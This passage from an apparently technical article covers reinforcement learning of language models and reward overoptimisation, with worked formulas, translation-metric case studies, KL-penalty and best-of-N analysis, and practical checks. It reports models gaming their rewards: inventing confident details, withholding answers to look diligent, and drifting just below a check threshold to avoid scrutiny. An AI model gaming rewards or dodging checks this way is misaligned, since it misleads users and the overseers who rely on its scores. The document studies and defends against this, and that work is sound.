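Even a genuine solution has limited value if a model finds it only once in 1,000 attempts. Someone with a proof checker or a good set of unit tests can search for it, but it doesn't help someone who can't recognise the right answer, and a trainer who uses groups of eight will rarely see it. On a hard version of the graph-colouring task, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. The model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts both before and after training, so this doesn't count as expansion, but for most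 users a model that usually failed now usually works.

### Small open models and frontier models

None of these studies tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues say their explanation remains unverified above seven billion. By late 2026, frontier models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs were new to mathematics, but they don't show which stage of training made them possible. A new proof may combine steps that the pretrained model could already write, and finding it may have taken many attempts. Finding out which stage was responsible would require the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models generally keep private.

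The small-model results may not carry over to larger models or to agents. In the counts by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1% of the questions they had solved before, compared with 6% to 7% for the two ProRL models. Size could explain the difference, but the training recipes also differed. Yue and colleagues tested models that answer in one turn, and suggest that agents which act repeatedly and learn from the results may have experiences that a single-turn model can't generate.

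### A before-and-after test

A developer who has both checkpoints can run the comparison in six steps.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that the model won't train on, and keep a copy of the starting model. Use the same prompt wording and scoring rule for both models, and confirm that the rule accepts correct answers in each model's usual format.
2. Give both models the same temperature, nucleus setting and token limit. Yang recommends a limit at least as high as the one used in training. Repeat the test at one or two other temperatures in case the first choice favours one model.
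3. Draw the same number of outputs per prompt from each model, 256 for example, and report pass@k at several values such as 1, 8, 64 and 256. For rewards with more than two values, report the expected best of k instead.
4. Count the prompts solved by both models, only by the trained one, only by the starting one, and by neither. Then draw a second set from the starting model and compare it with the first in the same way, which shows how many prompts change category by chance.
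5. For prompts that only the trained model solved, draw several times as many outputs from the starting model. Do the same with the trained model for prompts that only the starting model solved.
6. Read the outputs for the prompts that remain. Check that the reasoning is valid, identify the step that makes the difference, and look for that step in the other model's failed attempts.

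## Checking that a higher reward means a better output

A wrong score does little harm while the model almost never writes the output in question, but it matters once training or search makes that output common. Methods that help a model find rare good outputs also help it find rare bad ones whose reward is too high.

### Gains that human raters didn't see

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early case in which Google's researchers trained models by maximum likelihood, then trained them further with a reward similar to BLEU. The further training raised a single English-to-French model's BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. The researchers then combined eight models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

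| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Eight models before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Eight models after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The researchers suggest that the sample was too small, that raters can't notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU, or that BLEU doesn't match human judgments of quality. Between the first two rows, the rating rose by about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, but Google left the reinforcement stage out of its experiments on production data.

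A similar gap appeared in 2025 with much stronger metrics. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) describes training a translation model with GRPO, using rewards that included XCOMET-XXL, a neural metric, and scores from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The team reported first place in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25, that year's main translation competition. Those rankings were based on automatic scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned that such scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their translations.

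Professional translators later judged translations in 16 of the language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The table shows where Tencent's system placed in five of them. A range means that the ratings did not separate it from the systems ranked next to it.

| Translation from English into | Automatic rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
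| Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

Human raters gave the system 3.2 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic, while they gave GPT-4.1 77.0. They also rated several other systems with good automatic scores below 4, perhaps because these systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain the system's lower human ranking, though it was still the best system in its size-limited category for ten language pairs. The ratings show that the metrics overstated the system's quality, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning made it worse, because nobody rated the model from before that training.

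### How quality rises and then falls

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

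They measured how far the language model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true quality closely followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \;\text{ for best-of-N}, \qquad d\,(a - b\ln d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence is about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so a curve that peaks at 100 samples would take about five million to lose the whole gain. That extrapolates far beyond the 60,000 samples they tested, but it suggests that overdoing best-of-N does its damage slowly. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further.

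Random noise in the scores explains only part of this. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the reward model might keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

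A bigger reward model or more training comparisons raised the peak, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger language model reached its peak at nearly the same distance as a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem.

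*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking of outputs is still right, so best-of-N doesn't suffer. The harmful errors are the ones that favour some outputs over others.

True quality doesn't always fall as the reward rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of one to two billion parameters against small reward models, with a KL penalty, and measured quality with two larger reward models. Quality levelled off while the reward kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality fell noticeably only in a run with a weaker penalty.

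An average can stay level while behaviour changes greatly. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. One reward model gave higher rewards to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Another gave higher rewards to signs of diligence, and models trained on it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training.

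### What a KL penalty protects and what it blocks

A KL penalty is the usual protection against these errors. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the trainer maximises, for each prompt,

$$\sum_y p(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}$$

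Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\ln\big(p^*(y)/p_0(y)\big) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$. The optimum is therefore the starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one.

The table applies this to the four-output example. The last column assumes that D is worthless despite its reward of 1.0, and that the other three rewards are correct.

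| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of D | Average reward | Average quality if D is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01% | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 0.12% | 0.514 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 58% | 0.810 | 0.225 |

D's probability jumps because the penalty means a rare output needs a higher reward to become as probable as a common one. A is 9,000 times as probable as D at the start, so D catches up only if its reward is higher than A's by at least $\beta\ln 9{,}000$, or about $9.1\beta$. That is 0.91 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.46 when $\beta$ is 0.05. D's reward is 0.5 higher than A's, which is enough only when $\beta$ is 0.05.

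A penalty of 0.1 gives up most of the possible gain if D really is the best output, but it prevents a serious failure if D's reward is a mistake. The formula uses only the reward and the starting probability, so its result is the same whether a rare output is excellent or was given a high reward by mistake.

The narrow starting model offered similar protection because it almost never produced D. Higher temperatures, pass@k training and outside solutions weaken that protection, so a trainer who widens the search needs a more accurate reward, or at least more checking.

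A KL penalty doesn't improve the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the outputs are improving either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The reward rose over the same steps, and the logged divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the answers were longer and cited more sources, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points.

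### When more samples hurt

Best-of-N has no separate penalty, so the number of samples alone controls how far the search goes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far it falls short of a better policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ measures how poorly the starting model covers the better policy's outputs, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward's average squared error on the starting model's own outputs. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term because a good output is more likely to appear, but it increases the second because an overrated output is also more likely to appear. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss does grow like the second term.

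The error measure can be misleadingly small because it averages over what the model usually writes. If D is worthless, the reward is wrong by 1.0 on one output in 10,000. The average squared error is then 0.0001 and its square root is only 0.01, but best-of-N can still select D.

| Samples | Average reward of the winner | Average quality if D is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| 16 | 0.579 | 0.577 |
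| 100 | 0.604 | 0.594 |
| 1,000 | 0.638 | 0.543 |
| 10,000 | 0.853 | 0.221 |

The last two rows can't be predicted from the first three. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the worst of three outputs has a probability of 2% and the highest reward. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it would pass a test on ordinary samples. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.47 with 100.

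Huang, Block and colleagues propose a more cautious way to choose. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to return each output with probability

$$p_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{R(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

It first draws $N$ outputs and uses their rewards to find the threshold $\lambda$ at which these probabilities sum to one. It then goes through the candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds $\lambda$, and returns the first one accepted.

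An output's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with reward. In the four-output example with $\beta = 0.05$, D's probability rises about 11-fold, to 0.11%, while the KL penalty at the same $\beta$ raises it nearly 6,000-fold. For a fixed $\beta$, the algorithm guarantees a minimum level of quality however many samples it draws. However, D would stay rare even if it were excellent.

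The researchers tested this on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 samples per problem. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the cautious method left it about the same. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised it by 12% to 13%. The researchers tuned $\beta$ for each case but kept the number of samples fixed, which favours the cautious method, because best-of-N might have done as well with a well-chosen, smaller N. The cautious method's practical advantage is that choosing too large an N does less harm.

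### A measure kept out of training

The simplest check is to track a second measure not used for training or choosing outputs. It must differ in kind from the reward, as Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. They had a model write 20 Chinese translations of each English text and chose among them by minimum Bayes risk with COMET, a neural metric.

| Measure | Ordinary greedy output | Chosen with COMET |
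|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |
| chrF, based on shared characters | 43.23 | 39.75 |

A developer who checked the result with XCOMET or MetricX would have seen a clear improvement. These metrics use similar networks trained on similar data, so they may share COMET's mistakes. BLEU and chrF are crude, so their fall doesn't prove the translations got worse, but a disagreement this large is a good reason to ask human raters.

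For programs, a suitable second measure is a set of tests written separately from the training tests. For mathematics, it could check the reasoning, since a lucky guess can earn the full reward.

The two measures become easier to compare if the developer divides each by its standard deviation on the starting model's outputs. Wang, Du and colleagues then compute the share of the reward gain that the second measure doesn't support:

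$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in the second measure}}{\text{gain in the reward}}$$

If the reward has risen by 2.0 standard deviations and the second measure by 1.2, the share of the reward's rise that the second measure doesn't match is 40%. A share above 100% means that the second measure has fallen. In one of their runs the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the trend during training is more informative than a single value. The share is unreliable early on, so they calculate it only once the reward has risen by at least a quarter of a standard deviation.

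### Reading the outputs with the highest rewards

People should read the highest-scoring outputs at several points in training, because training will make these outputs more common. The most useful to read are those the starting model rarely produced and those on which the reward and the second measure disagree most. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt with nearly equal quality scores but very different rewards. In 228 such pairs, the answers with higher rewards tended to have more formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, disclaimers and lists of resources. A developer can make this comparison and correct the reward before training starts.

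Reviewers should also read a random sample. Wang, Du and colleagues checked some answers during training by replacing their rewards with scores from the better models and penalising answers that had been overrated. Checking random answers worked as well as checking suspicious ones. They also found slightly more answers than expected just below the threshold that triggered a targeted check, an early sign that a model can learn to avoid a predictable rule.

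Raters can judge whether training has improved the outputs overall by comparing outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. Google's test suggests that 500 sentences may be too few to detect a small gain. The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest improvement that would justify the extra training.

### When to stop

It is best to set a stopping rule before training, because a rising reward curve can make it tempting to continue. One reasonable rule is to save checkpoints regularly, stop once the second measure has failed to improve at several checks in a row, and keep the checkpoint that scored highest on it. Checks should begin early, since the legal model lost a third of its accuracy between steps 15 and 45. For best-of-N, N can similarly be chosen by the second measure on held-out prompts. Choosing a checkpoint this way also favours checkpoints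 whose scores are inflated by errors in that measure, so the final human comparison should use prompts that were not used to make the choice.

The amount of preference data gives a rough idea of how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\ln M$, further optimisation adds little and risks exploiting errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The formula leaves out constants that vary between tasks, so it is better for adjusting an existing limit than for setting the first one.

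After stopping, the developer can collect new ratings on the trained model's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ such rounds adds quality in proportion to $\ln k$. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows the problem but helps less each time.
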